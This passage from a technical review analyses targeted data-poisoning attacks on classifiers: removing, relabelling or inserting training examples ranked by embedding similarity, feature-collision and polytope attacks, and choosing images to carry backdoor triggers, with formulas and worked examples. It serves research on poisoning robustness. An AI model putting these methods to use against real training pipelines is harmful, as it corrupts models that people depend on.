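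An attacker could therefore estimate influence on a small network and lose little accuracy if the victim is a larger network of the same family. But a correlation of 0.21 is already low, and Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current attribution methods and to randomness in training. They also varied only network size, and TRAK's rankings transferred poorly when Singla and colleagues changed the architecture.

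Consistent influence helps the nearest-neighbour attack only if the surrogate's embedding places the influential examples near the target. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) tested this on image generators whose influential training images were known. Embeddings from CLIP and from DINO, a vision model trained without labels, found those images at rates well above chance. Because visual similarity is not the same as influence, the paper also adds a linear layer on top of the embedding, trained to move influential images closer to the images they affect. The layer can reorder the neighbours because it can stretch some directions more than others. To use this method against a classifier, an attacker would need examples of which training images had influenced which predictions, and collecting those would require training many models.

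## How the victim's decision rule decides the outcome

Removing the same examples from the same data can change one victim's answer but not another's, as the six cats and dogs from the earlier example show. The target input is at (1, 0), and the attacker wants the label "dog" and removes cats in order of cosine similarity, first a, then b, then c.

| Victim | Without a | Without a and b | Without a, b and c |
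|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example, cosine | cat | dog | dog |
| Nearest example, Euclidean | cat | dog | dog |
| Vote of three nearest, cosine | cat | cat | dog |
| Nearest class mean, Euclidean | cat | cat | dog |
| Decision tree with one split | cat | cat | dog or a tie |

The last three victims hold out until the third removal, which is one more than the square-root limit allows for six examples.

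### Nearest-neighbour votes

For a K-nearest-neighbour victim, a short formula gives the number of removals. Take two classes and an odd K. The wanted label wins once it has (K + 1)/2 of the votes. Rank all the training examples by distance from the target input, and let R be the rank of the example that would complete this majority. That is the nearest example with the wanted label if K is 1, the second nearest if K is 3 and the third nearest if K is 5. Each time the attacker removes a closer example with the source label, this example moves up one place. It enters the vote after

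$$r = R - K$$

removals. In the cosine ranking, the dogs e and f have ranks 3 and 6. The attack therefore needs 3 − 1 = 2 removals when K is 1, and 6 − 3 = 3 when K is 3.

Removing any r of the closer examples with the source label works, so removing the nearest first is as good as any other choice. This holds only if the attacker and the victim measure distance the same way. By Euclidean distance, e ranks second, behind b, so removing b alone flips the prediction of a victim that uses the single nearest example. An attacker who ranks by cosine similarity removes a first, so the attack fails with a budget of one but succeeds with a budget of two.

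When the victim uses five neighbours and the attacker can remove 20 examples, the attack succeeds if the third-nearest example with the wanted label is among the nearest 25. If one nearby example in ten has the wanted label, the third will be at about rank 30, and the attack needs about 25 removals. It would need about nine if K = 1 and about 65 if K = 15. Gao and colleagues found that K-nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on all 60,000 MNIST images withstand far more removals than additions or replacements. This may be because the example that takes a removed neighbour's place often has the source label too, whereas an added example can have the wanted label. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022) report in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* that an attacker who can add examples anywhere needs to add at most half of K, rounded up.

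The formula assumes that K stays fixed. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that practical implementations choose K by testing many values on held-back parts of the training data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Removing examples can change that choice, even if the examples are far from the target input. In the cats and dogs example, once a and b are removed, a victim that chooses K = 1 predicts "dog" and one that chooses K = 3 predicts "cat". The nearest-neighbour attack does not account for this change in K.

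Li and colleagues built a tool for K-nearest-neighbour victims that either finds a set of training examples whose removal changes the prediction or proves that no such set exists. It also covers removals that change the prediction by changing K. On CIFAR-10, with up to 150 removals, it reached a definite answer for every test case. Researchers can therefore work out exactly how vulnerable such a victim is to removals, which they cannot yet do for a neural network.

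### Class means

A nearest-mean classifier averages the embeddings of each class and gives an input the label of the closest average. Suppose the source class has n examples with mean μ, and the attacker removes m of them, whose own mean is p. If μ′ is the mean of the examples that remain, then nμ = mp + (n − m)μ′, and so

$$\mu' - \mu = \frac{m\,(\mu - p)}{n - m}$$

The class mean moves directly away from the removed examples. For the four cats, μ is (1.125, 0.45). Removing a and b, whose mean is (1.5, 0.25), moves μ to (0.75, 0.65). Its distance from the target input rises from 0.47 to 0.70, but the dogs' mean is 0.83 away, so the victim still predicts "cat". Removing c as well leaves only d, at a distance of 1, and the victim predicts "dog".

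In a larger class the movement is small. If the removed examples are so close to the target input t that p is practically equal to t, the formula becomes

$$\mu' - t = \frac{n}{n-m}\,(\mu - t)$$

Removing 20 examples from a class of 200 moves the class mean 11% further from the target, while removing 223 from a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 moves it less than 5% further. In the CIFAR-10 case, the attack flips only inputs that were already almost as close to the wanted label's mean as to the mean of the class that lost examples.

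The nearest examples are also not the best ones to remove here, because the mean moves furthest from the target when the removed examples lie on the far side of the target from the mean. Among the cats, removing c alone moves the mean to 0.60 from the target, compared with 0.56 for a and 0.53 for b, although c comes third in the cosine ranking. An attacker who also removed dogs could succeed with two removals, f and a. Removing f leaves e as the dogs' mean, at a distance of 0.50, and removing a moves the cats' mean to 0.56. The nearest-neighbour attack cannot select this pair because it never removes examples with the wanted label.

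### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the closest examples on either side, which are called the support vectors. Removing any other example does not change the boundary, because the support vectors still rule out any wider gap.

Suppose four cats lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 4, and two dogs lie at 8 and 9. The cat at 4 and the dog at 8 are the support vectors, and the boundary is halfway between them, at 6. A target input at 5.5 is therefore classified as a cat. Removing its nearest cat, at 4, moves the boundary to 5, and the target is then classified as a dog. For a target at 1.2, the three nearest cats are those at 1, 2 and 0. Removing all three leaves the boundary at 6, so the target is still classified as a cat.

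The attack can therefore use up all its removals without any effect when the target is well inside its own class, while a target near the boundary may have support vectors among its nearest neighbours. When the classes overlap, an SVM has to tolerate some errors, and examples inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary also become support vectors. More of the removals then have some effect, but the training procedure limits how much any one example can contribute.

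### A linear layer on fixed embeddings

Some victims, like the dog-and-fish classifier of Shafahi and colleagues, train only the last layer. If that layer is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the embedding into a probability, every example has at least a small effect. With two classes, the usual penalty on large weights and no constant term, the trained layer's score for the target input is

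$$s_t = \frac{1}{\lambda n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\; \varphi_i^{\top} \varphi_t$$

Here λ is the penalty strength, φ is an embedding, yᵢ is the example's label (1 or 0), and pᵢ is the probability that the layer gives to label 1. A positive score means label 1. The score is a kind of weighted vote over all the training examples. As in the influence formula, each example's weight depends on its similarity to the target and on how badly the layer fits it.

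Removing the nearest examples takes away votes with high similarity. But the layer then retrains on the remaining examples and fits those of that class slightly less well, so their differences yᵢ − pᵢ grow and partly make up for the lost votes. This is one reason a fairly large number of removals may be necessary even for a simple linear layer.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues on text classifiers show how much an attacker can gain by allowing for this adjustment. Their simpler method scores every training example once and removes the highest-ranked ones first. Their better method updates the model as if the chosen examples were already gone, then rescores those examples and looks for a smaller set among them. For graded essays represented by word counts, this cut the average set from 352 examples to 134. A cosine ranking is also a single pass, but rescoring cannot improve it because removing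 examples doesn't change the similarities.

Finding the best possible set is hard even for linear victims. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the corresponding problem for relabelling is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each feature value is within each class. For a new input, it multiplies each class's estimates for the input's feature values by that class's share of the training examples, then picks the class with the largest product. It is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within a class.

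Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, write the product for features with a limited set of values. If a class has N examples and Eⱼ of them share the target's value for feature j, then with d features the class's score is proportional to

$$\frac{E_1 E_2 \cdots E_d}{N^{\,d-1}}$$

Suppose there are 100 cats and 100 dogs with three features each. The target's three values occur in 10, 20 and 30 of the cats and in 8, 15 and 25 of the dogs, which gives scores of 0.60 for cat and 0.30 for dog. If the attacker removes four cats that share all three values with the target, the counts fall to 6, 16 and 26 and N falls to 96. The score for cat drops to 0.27, so the victim predicts "dog". Removing four of the 200 animals reverses a two-to-one lead because each removal lowers all three factors at once. The rarest value matters most, since its count falls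 by 40%.

Examples close to the target tend to share many of its values, so this rule should suit a nearest-neighbour attack when there are many features and some of the target's values are rare. Bian and colleagues study a different manipulation, in which the attacker blanks out individual cells of the data table. They give an efficient method for finding the smallest number of cells to blank out for a single target input, but the problem is NP-complete for several targets at once and at least three features.

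### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. Each path ends in a leaf, and an input gets the most common label among the training examples in its leaf. At each step, training picks the test that makes the labels in the two resulting groups as uniform as possible.

With the six cats and dogs, the best single test is whether the second number is at most 0.4. The cats a, b and c pass it and form one leaf, which the target input also falls into. Removing a and b leaves c alone in that leaf, so the target is still labelled "cat". If c is also removed, two tests are equally good. One labels the target "dog", and the other puts it in a leaf with one cat and one dog.

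An attacker can flip a decision tree's prediction either by changing the majority in the target's leaf or by changing the tests that lead there. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) illustrates both with 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The best test puts nine numbers on the left, seven white and two black. If an attacker removes any two or fewer of the 13, that test remains one of the best, and the white share on the left stays between 5/7 and 1. Checking this by brute force would require training 92 trees. If the test never changed, the attacker would have to remove six of the seven white numbers to give black the majority.

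Their tool, Antidote, follows all possible trees at once, using ranges instead of exact counts. They applied it to MNIST images of ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images and trees two tests deep. For 38 of 100 test images, Antidote proved that removing up to 64 training images could not change the label. The other 62 may also be safe, because the ranges are too loose to prove safety in every case where it holds. Drews and colleagues note that decision trees have a reputation for changing a lot when their data changes slightly, and that the Antidote results show some stability.

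A shallow tree has large leaves, and changing the label a large leaf predicts takes many removals. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf holds a single label has small leaves, so the 20 nearest examples with the source label may include everything in the target's leaf. But the size of the leaf matters less than how evenly its labels are divided. In a tree with only one test, built for a set of iris flowers, Drews and colleagues found a leaf split equally between two species, where a single example could decide the label.

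### Neural networks trained from scratch

A neural network that trains all its layers learns its embedding after the removal, so no simple count of removals exists for it.

Sets of removals that flip such a network's prediction do seem to exist. Barash and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Their genetic search, which had access to the victim's configuration, succeeded for 80% of target reviews. The network's accuracy was only about 80%, so its confidence was probably low on many reviews, which would make them easier to flip. They give no result for the nearest-neighbour attack on this task.

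Gao and colleagues found that neural networks, which fit their training data closely, were easier to fool than K-nearest-neighbour classifiers with a large K. But their attacker added copies of the target input with a false label, which a network can memorise. An omission attack adds nothing false for the network to memorise, so networks are not necessarily easier to fool this way.

### Results by victim

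Barash and colleagues tested several of these decision rules on small datasets. Each synthetic dataset had 400 points in a plane, drawn around two centres, one for the source label and one for the wanted label. They describe 50 such datasets for each combination of attack and victim. The MNIST test also had 50 repeats, each using 200 images of each of two randomly chosen digits. In each repeat, they trained the victim, picked a target image that it labelled correctly, removed 20 training images and retrained. The limit for the synthetic data was also 20 removals, the square root of 400. Twenty removals are 5% of the data, or 10% of the source class if all come from that class.

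Here, the nearest-neighbour attack used coordinates or pixels without a surrogate, so its choice of examples did not depend on the victim. The last column below shows results for the genetic search when given the victim's exact configuration.

| Data | Victim | Nearest-neighbour attack | Genetic search, victim known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Decision tree | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic | Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 |
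| Synthetic | SVM | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic | Naive Bayes | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| MNIST, two digits | Naive Bayes | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, two digits | Neural network | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, three digits | Neural network | 0.69 | 1.00 |

With 50 independent trials, the standard error of a success rate s is √(s(1 − s)/50), which is about 4 percentage points for the decision tree's 0.90 and 7 points for the SVM's 0.48. The 17-point gap between the neural network and the SVM on the synthetic data is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. The decision tree's lead over the neural network and the SVM's lead over naive Bayes are each more than three times their standard errors.

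The number of trials is uncertain. Fifty trials can only produce multiples of 0.02, but the reported figures include 0.65, 0.17 and 0.45. Barash and colleagues also mention repeating each experiment several times, which may explain these figures. With 100 trials, the errors would be about 30% smaller than with 50.

On the synthetic data in *Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks*, the nearest-neighbour attack's success rate ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the victim, although the paper presents omission as effective against any learner. The genetic search results help explain this range. Against the SVM, the search found removals that worked in 87% of cases, so the nearest examples were often the wrong ones to remove, which would be expected if they included few support vectors. Against the decision tree, removing the nearest examples worked about as well as the best removals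 the search found. This would make sense if the tree had small leaves, because removing the target's neighbours would then empty the leaf containing the target.

Naive Bayes was hard to flip with either method on the synthetic data. The main results omit the nearest-neighbour attack against a nearest-neighbour victim, where the attack's choice of examples is the best possible.

### Why naive Bayes changes places

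Naive Bayes resisted the nearest-neighbour attack better than any other victim in the synthetic test, but on MNIST the attack succeeded against it in 80% of cases, and its predictions were easier to flip than the neural network's. Sampling error can't account for a 63-point difference. Barash and colleagues note the change for the genetic search but do not explain it. The explanations below are inferences from how the classifier works.

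Their victim was Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each feature in each class by a mean and a variance instead of counting values. The class mean moves by the same formula as in a nearest-mean classifier, so removing 20 of 200 points close to the target moves the mean about 11% further from the target. The variances also change somewhat, but the synthetic data had only two features, so there are few small changes to add up. Most target inputs would keep their label.

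An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the classifier adds up the evidence from all of them as if they were independent. Neighbouring pixels usually change together, so it counts nearly the same evidence many times. Small shifts in each pixel's mean and variance can then add up to a large shift in the total.

Pixels that are almost always blank may matter even more. Suppose only one of the 200 training images of a source digit has ink at a pixel near the edge, with a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the target image has the same brightness there. The variance of this pixel in the source class is about 50, and the target's ink lowers the logarithm of the source label's score by about 100. If the attacker removes that one image, the variance falls to zero, and software has to add a small amount to every variance to avoid dividing by zero. By default, the *GaussianNB* classifier in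 the Python library scikit-learn adds only a billionth of the largest variance among the features. For MNIST this is at most about 0.000016, so the same ink now lowers the logarithm of the score by more than 300 million.

One missing image could then outweigh the evidence from all the other pixels, if at least one image of the wanted digit has ink in the same place. The images nearest to the target by pixel distance are likely to include those that share its unusual strokes, so a nearest-neighbour attack would tend to remove them. Barash and colleagues do not name their software, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, adding a larger amount to the variances should sharply reduce the 80%.

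The neural network's fall from 0.65 on the synthetic data to 0.45 on MNIST is only about twice its standard error. The fall may be due to wider gaps between digits than between the two clouds of points.

### The learner-independence theorem

Barash and colleagues' theorem about a ball around the target input applies to every learning algorithm of a certain kind. It has two classes, source and wanted, and these premises:

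1. Inputs come from a continuous probability distribution P, and a fixed function f gives each its true label, with no errors in the training labels.
2. The learner works for every distribution and every labelling. Given enough examples, its error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the lowest that any classifier of its type could reach. Call the resulting ceiling on its error β.
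3. There is a ball around the target input in which inputs with the wanted label make up more than a share γ of all inputs, and γ is larger than β.
4. The attacker can replace P with a new distribution P′ that has no source-label inputs in the ball. Their probability goes to the wanted-label inputs there instead. This stands for removing every source-label example from the ball.

The theorem's first conclusion is that the trained victim gives the wanted label to at least a γ − β share of all inputs, all inside the ball. Under P′, the victim's total error is below β, so the wanted-label inputs it mislabels in the ball make up less than a β share of all inputs. The wanted-label inputs in the ball make up more than a γ share, so the victim labels more than a γ − β share correctly. The same bound holds under P, because the attacker has only added probability to these inputs.

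The second conclusion is that the victim's error on the original distribution is at most β + γ′ if source-label inputs in the ball made up a share of less than γ′ of all inputs.

For example, suppose β is 2%, and the ball contains 5% of all inputs with the wanted label and up to 3% with the source label. After the attack, the victim gives the wanted label to inputs in the ball that make up at least 3% of all inputs, and its overall error is at most 5%.

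These conclusions do not establish that the target input's label changes. Barash and colleagues note that the probability of drawing the exact target from a continuous distribution is zero, so they work with a ball. But even within the ball, the proof counts only inputs whose true label is already the wanted one. A victim trained on the original distribution also has an error below β, so by the same argument it gives them the wanted label on a share of at least γ − β. The first conclusion is therefore true whether or not anyone removes anything.

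The target and the other source-label inputs in the ball have probability zero under P′, so the learner's guarantee does not restrict how the victim labels them. If the learner can produce f, it may return f, which makes no errors under P′ and still gives the target its source label. The attack would then fail even though every premise holds.

If all the training examples near the target have the label the attacker wants, a learner will often give the target that label too. A nearest-neighbour classifier always does if the attacker removes examples with other labels far enough out from the target. For other victims, the outcome depends on the decision rule, which the theorem does not cover.

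The premises are also hard to meet in the experiments. Barash and colleagues argue that all their victims satisfy the second premise because a computer stores each adjustable number with finite precision, so each type of victim has a finite number of possible classifiers. That is true, but the standard bound for finite classes requires a great deal of data. Their MNIST network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, which makes about 12,900 adjustable numbers. With 32 bits for each, the bound requires about 57 million examples to guarantee an error within 10 percentage points of the best possible, whereas the experiments used 400. Neural networks regularly learn from far less data than such bounds require, but guaranteeing that they will do so requires a different argument.

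The budget causes a further difficulty. The theorem lets the attacker clear the ball completely, but in the actual attack Barash and colleagues "restrict the number of omitted points to a given budget" and rely on experiments to show that this is enough. For a target well inside its own class, a ball that reaches enough wanted-label inputs may contain most of the source class. In the cat and dog example, a ball that includes both dogs also includes all four cats.

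Clearing the ball is harder in larger datasets because the limit on removals grows only as the square root of the dataset's size. If source-label examples in the ball make up 3% of the data, clearing it takes 12 removals from a set of 400, which is within the limit of 20. For a set of 50,000, it takes 1,500 removals, but the limit is 223. In general, a square-root limit allows removing a share q of the data only if the set has at most 1/q² examples, or about 1,100 when q is 3%.

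Gao and colleagues, by contrast, proved that if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set, some learner stays accurate on nearly all target inputs once the training set is large enough. They assume that some classifier of the type being learned labels every input correctly, and that a learner can approximate it well when nobody tampers with the data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) restates the budget condition as corruption of a vanishing fraction of the data. A budget that grows with the square root of the training set's size meets this condition, because its share of the data shrinks towards zero. The result holds even if the attacker can replace examples with anything.

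The two theorems are compatible because Barash and colleagues' theorem lets the attacker remove a fixed share of the data. Gao and colleagues show only that resistant learners exist, such as votes among models trained on separate parts of the data. Their result does not make any particular neural network or decision tree safe. It also gives little reassurance for a training set of 400, where the square-root limit still allows the attacker to remove 20 of the 400 examples.

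## Relabelling, adding and marking examples instead of removing them

An attacker who has ranked the training examples by similarity to the target input can relabel the top-ranked ones instead of deleting them, which usually takes fewer examples. An attacker who can add or alter examples can also give the target new neighbours.

### Relabelling the nearest examples

If an example is removed from a nearest-neighbour vote, the next nearest example replaces it. If the replacement also has the source label, the vote stays the same. A relabelled example stays in the vote and counts towards the label the attacker wants.

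In the example with four cats and two dogs, a victim that uses cosine similarity and K = 3 counts the cats a and b and the dog e. Changing a's label to "dog" gives the dogs a majority, whereas flipping this vote by removal took three examples. With two classes and an odd K, the number of labels to change is

$$\frac{K+1}{2} - v$$

where v is the number of voting neighbours that already have the wanted label. If one nearby example in ten has the wanted label, a five-neighbour vote takes about 25 removals but at most three relabellings.

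Relabelling also works better with a poor surrogate. In the earlier case, the surrogate's ten nearest cats included only four of the victim's ten nearest, and removing the surrogate's ten left the answer at "cat". Relabelling those ten as dogs changes the answer to "dog" if at least three of the four shared examples are among the five that vote. If the four are randomly placed among the victim's ten, the chance of this is about 26%.

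Nearness is a better guide to relabelling than to removal for a linear layer too. In the influence formula, removing an example that the model already fits well has little effect because its residual is small. Relabelling replaces the gradient for the old label y with the gradient for the new label y′:

$$(p_i - y'_i)\,\varphi_i - (p_i - y_i)\,\varphi_i = (y_i - y'_i)\,\varphi_i$$

The predicted probability p cancels out. Since the labels are 0 and 1, the remaining factor is always 1 or −1, so the size of the effect depends only on the similarity. In the earlier comparison of two frogs, removing the less similar frog, B, had about 17 times the effect of removing A, but relabelling A has 1.8 times the effect of relabelling B. This may be why Singla and colleagues' embedding ranking came closer to the best datamodels for relabelling than for removal.

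A similar ranking is provably the best for SVMs with a very low cap on each example's contribution, which *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers. Such an SVM scores the target by summing the training labels (1 or −1), each weighted by that example's similarity to the target. The smallest successful attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, largest first, until the sum changes sign. If the similarity is the cosine and is never negative, the attack relabels the source-label examples in the order of the cosine ranking. For the six cats and dogs, the similarities total 3.52 for "cat" and 1.18 for "dog". Relabelling a and b changes the prediction to "dog", by 3.13 to 1.56, whereas removing them leaves "cat" ahead by 1.56 to 1.18.

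### Linear classifiers with an unknown training procedure

Gupta and colleagues studied an attacker who knows that the victim is a linear classifier but not how it is trained. They looked for the fewest label changes that would let some linear classifier fit all the training labels and give the target input the label the attacker wants. For one handwritten 0, changing two training labels was enough to let such a classifier label it "4".

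Finding the exact number is infeasible for large datasets, so they also compute an upper bound. They temporarily add copies of the target with the wanted label, one more than there are training examples, and train a linear classifier on the result. They then relabel the original examples that this classifier gets wrong. Across 15 datasets, the average bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels.

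They then relabelled those examples, retrained without the copies and checked the target's label. They compared the results with *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023), which uses influence functions to estimate how each label change would affect the predicted probability. That method requires the victim's model and loss function, and its average number of changes includes only inputs for which it found a solution.

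| Data | Training examples | Labels changed, Gupta and colleagues | Wanted label after retraining | Labels changed, influence functions | Wanted label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 11 | 17% | 227 | 4% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 33% | 7,013 | 7% |
| Essay grades, word counts | 11,678 | 496 | 21% | 1,665 | 50% |
| Film reviews, word counts | 6,920 | 1,758 | 99% | 67 | 61% |

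An attack can be hard even when the bound is low. Changing 11 labels allowed some linear classifier to fit the digits and misclassify the target, but the victim usually learned a different classifier. On the film reviews, the attack nearly always worked, but it changed a quarter of the labels.

The influence method needed 67 label changes on those reviews, within the square-root limit of 83. Yang, Jain and Wallace needed an average of 151 removals for the same reviews, also using word counts and influence functions. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it fits the expectation that relabelling takes fewer examples. The disadvantage for the attacker is that relabelling leaves false labels in the data.

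### Creating a neighbour for the target

Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the labels of new examples can add a copy of the target with the wanted label. Without that control, an attacker who wants a frog classified as a ship needs an image that people will label "ship" but that the network embeds close to the frog.

Feature collision, the method behind their dog-and-fish attack, searches for such an image. It starts from an ordinary image b with the wanted label, here a ship, and uses a network f to compute

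$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the new image's embedding towards that of the target t, and the second keeps its pixels close to the original ship's. The weight β balances the two. Retraining the victim's last layer to put the doctored ship on the ship side of the boundary often puts the frog there too, because their embeddings are close.

An attacker who removes examples can only use neighbours already in the data, whereas feature collision creates a new one. But the new neighbour may be close to the target only in the embeddings of the network used to make it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, explain that a collision requires hundreds or thousands of numbers in the two images' embeddings to match, and that using several surrogates adds more. The altered image may then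 contain visible parts of the target, such as the fish's tail that appeared in one picture of a hook.

A doctored example may not change the target's label even if it is the closest training example to the target. Suppose the target is a cat at (1, 0) and the attacker adds a doctored dog at (1, 0.1). A linear classifier that labels a point "dog" whenever its second coordinate is above 0.05 gets the doctored dog right and still labels the target "cat". Suppose the attacker instead adds two doctored dogs at (0, 2) and (2, −2). Both are more than two units from the target, which is exactly halfway between them. A linear classifier's score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so any linear classifier that labels both as dogs must also label the target "dog".

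Zhu and colleagues' convex polytope attack extends this idea to more images. It alters several images with the wanted label until the target's embedding is a weighted average of theirs:

$$f(t) = \sum_j c_j\, f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

The embeddings of the altered images are the corners of a convex polytope, and the target lies inside it. Zhu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that gives the altered images the wanted label also gives it to the target if and only if the target is inside this polytope. The target can be anywhere inside the polytope, and its position can differ between surrogates. In tests on CIFAR-10, they altered five ship images to make the victim classify a frog as a ship, and the attack transferred to unknown networks better than feature collision did.

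The proof applies when the embedding is fixed. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes these methods as well suited to transfer learning. When the victim retrained every layer, surrounding the target in the last layer almost never worked, but Zhu and colleagues had much more success when they surrounded it in several layers at once.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) improved the attack by giving all the altered images equal weight, which puts the target at their average, in the middle of the polytope. The earlier version's optimisation did not move the target further once it was just inside the edge, so a slightly different network could place it outside again. Using equal weights raised the success rate. It also made the attack about ten times faster, because finding the weights had taken most of the time.

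These attackers don't need to know the other examples the victim trains its classifier on. Aghakhani and colleagues normally assume that the attacker knows the data used to pretrain the victim's network, but not the rest of the data used to adapt it. A removal attacker, however, needs access to the actual training examples.

### Inserting examples into a nearest-neighbour classifier

To change the prediction of a nearest-neighbour victim with K = 1, an attacker only has to add an example that has the wanted label and is closer to the target than the current nearest example. In the Euclidean version of the cats and dogs example, any dog less than 0.30 from the target works, so the suitable positions form a ball of radius 0.30 around the target.

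Vartanian and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to flip as many target inputs as possible. Each target has its own ball, and with K = 1 an inserted example flips every target whose ball contains it, so the best position is where the most balls overlap. They prove that finding this position is NP-hard even for one inserted example and K = 1.

The difficulty comes from combinations of balls. Each pair among three balls can overlap without all three sharing a point, so checking pairs is not enough. With a single target, there are no combinations to check, so the best insertion is easy to find.

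Their practical method inserts examples one at a time. With K = 1, it flips at least 63% as many targets as the best possible attack, provided it finds the best position at each step. On MNIST, ten insertions into a training set of 10,000 images flipped more than half of a pool of 50 targets.

Insertion worked better when the data had more dimensions. For random points in two dimensions, the best single insertion flipped fewer than three of ten targets on average, but in 32 dimensions it flipped all ten under Euclidean distance. This is probably because an example inserted near the centre of high-dimensional data can become a hub, the nearest neighbour of many targets.

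### Marking the least typical examples

Attackers also use neighbour searches to choose which training images should carry a backdoor trigger. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who supplies images for only the target class. The attacker adds a trigger to some of them and leaves their labels unchanged, without knowing the victim's model or the other classes.

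A pretrained network g turns each image x into an embedding. The attacker then finds its q nearest neighbours within the class and computes their average cosine distance:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(1 - \frac{g(x)\cdot g(x_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(x_i)\|}\right)$$

The attacker adds the trigger to the images with the highest scores, which are the least like the rest of their class. If the wanted label is "cat" and q is 2, cat d in the small example has the highest score, 0.075. It came last among the cats in the removal ranking.

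The order is reversed because the attacker wants the victim to learn something different. A network can recognise a typical frog by its ordinary features, so a small patch in the corner adds little useful information. If the frog is unusual, the patch may be the easiest way for the network to predict its label. In terms of the influence formula, the attacker uses distance to find images with large residuals. Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 between their score and a measure of how badly a network fits each image.

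They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a patch to 250 images, 5% of one class. The victim model then gave the target label to 86% of test images with the patch, compared with 31% when they chose the training images at random. With another trigger, marking the most typical images worked much worse than random choice. The advantage was small on a set of traffic signs, where the same kind of patch succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for random choice.

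This attack is a backdoor, so the attacker also has to alter the inputs. The score does not involve a specific target input. The success rate is measured over test images with the trigger, so it is not comparable with the share of individual targets that a removal attack flips.

### Choosing a varied set of examples

In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose backdoor images for an attacker who can also change labels. They use DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, to embed every image that doesn't already have the target label, and scale the embeddings to length one. They divide the images into as many clusters as the budget allows and select the image closest to the centre of each. They add the trigger to the selected images and change their labels to the target label.

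With 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the patch attack succeeded on 98% of test images with the trigger, compared with 81% when the images were chosen at random. The success rate was about 51% with a rule meant to keep every image close to a chosen one, which may pick images from sparse regions.

Typical images worked well here, although Nguyen and colleagues had found them to be poor choices. The false labels probably explain the difference. A frog labelled "ship" is already hard for the network to fit, so the attacker doesn't need an unusual image. Choosing a varied set also keeps the attacker from using 20 similar images. Both parts of the rule helped, since picking a random image from each cluster lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points.

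The choice of surrogate mattered little. Five pretrained networks gave success rates between 95.5% and 98.3%. Dividing images into broad groups probably requires less agreement between networks than identifying the exact neighbours of one input.

A removal attacker can't use the same rule unchanged, because removing one image leaves its near-copies in the training set, whereas the victim can learn the trigger for a whole cluster from one marked image.

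## What the reported success rates measure

Only one experiment, by Barash and colleagues on CIFAR-10, directly tests an omission attack that ranks images by the cosine similarity of a surrogate's embeddings. They trained each victim model on 2,500 images, 250 from each of the ten classes. The attacker used GoogLeNet as the surrogate and removed at most 50 images. The attack success rate was 0.15 against MobileNetV2, 0.14 against VGG11 and 0.25 against ResNet-18.

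The method limits the budget to the square root of the dataset's size, so 50 images was the most it allowed for a dataset of 2,500. That is 2% of the data, but if all 50 came from the target's class, that class would lose a fifth of its images. On the full CIFAR-10, the class would lose about 4.5%, so the attack would probably do worse there.

Barash and colleagues compare their results with 0.085, the black-box score of Bullseye Polytope in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Because the two experiments used different budgets, victims and definitions of success, the apparent advantage of removing genuine images over altering them is inconclusive.

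### The benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had tested poisoning attacks under conditions too different for the success rates to be compared. When Schwarzschild's group repeated the original test of feature collision, the attack succeeded in 92% of trials. When they replaced the older type of network used in that test with a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded in 4%.

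They also found that the share of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. When they kept the share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while a backdoor attack's rose from 6% to 92%. A success rate at 2% of a small training set therefore does not predict the rate at 2% of a large one.

The part of the benchmark that Barash and colleagues cite uses transfer learning. Each victim is a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and its last layer is then trained on the first 250 images of each CIFAR-10 class. The attacker alters 25 of these 2,500 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Every attack is tested on the same 100 randomly chosen pairs of target and wanted label. A trial counts as a success only if the victim gives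 the target the wanted label.

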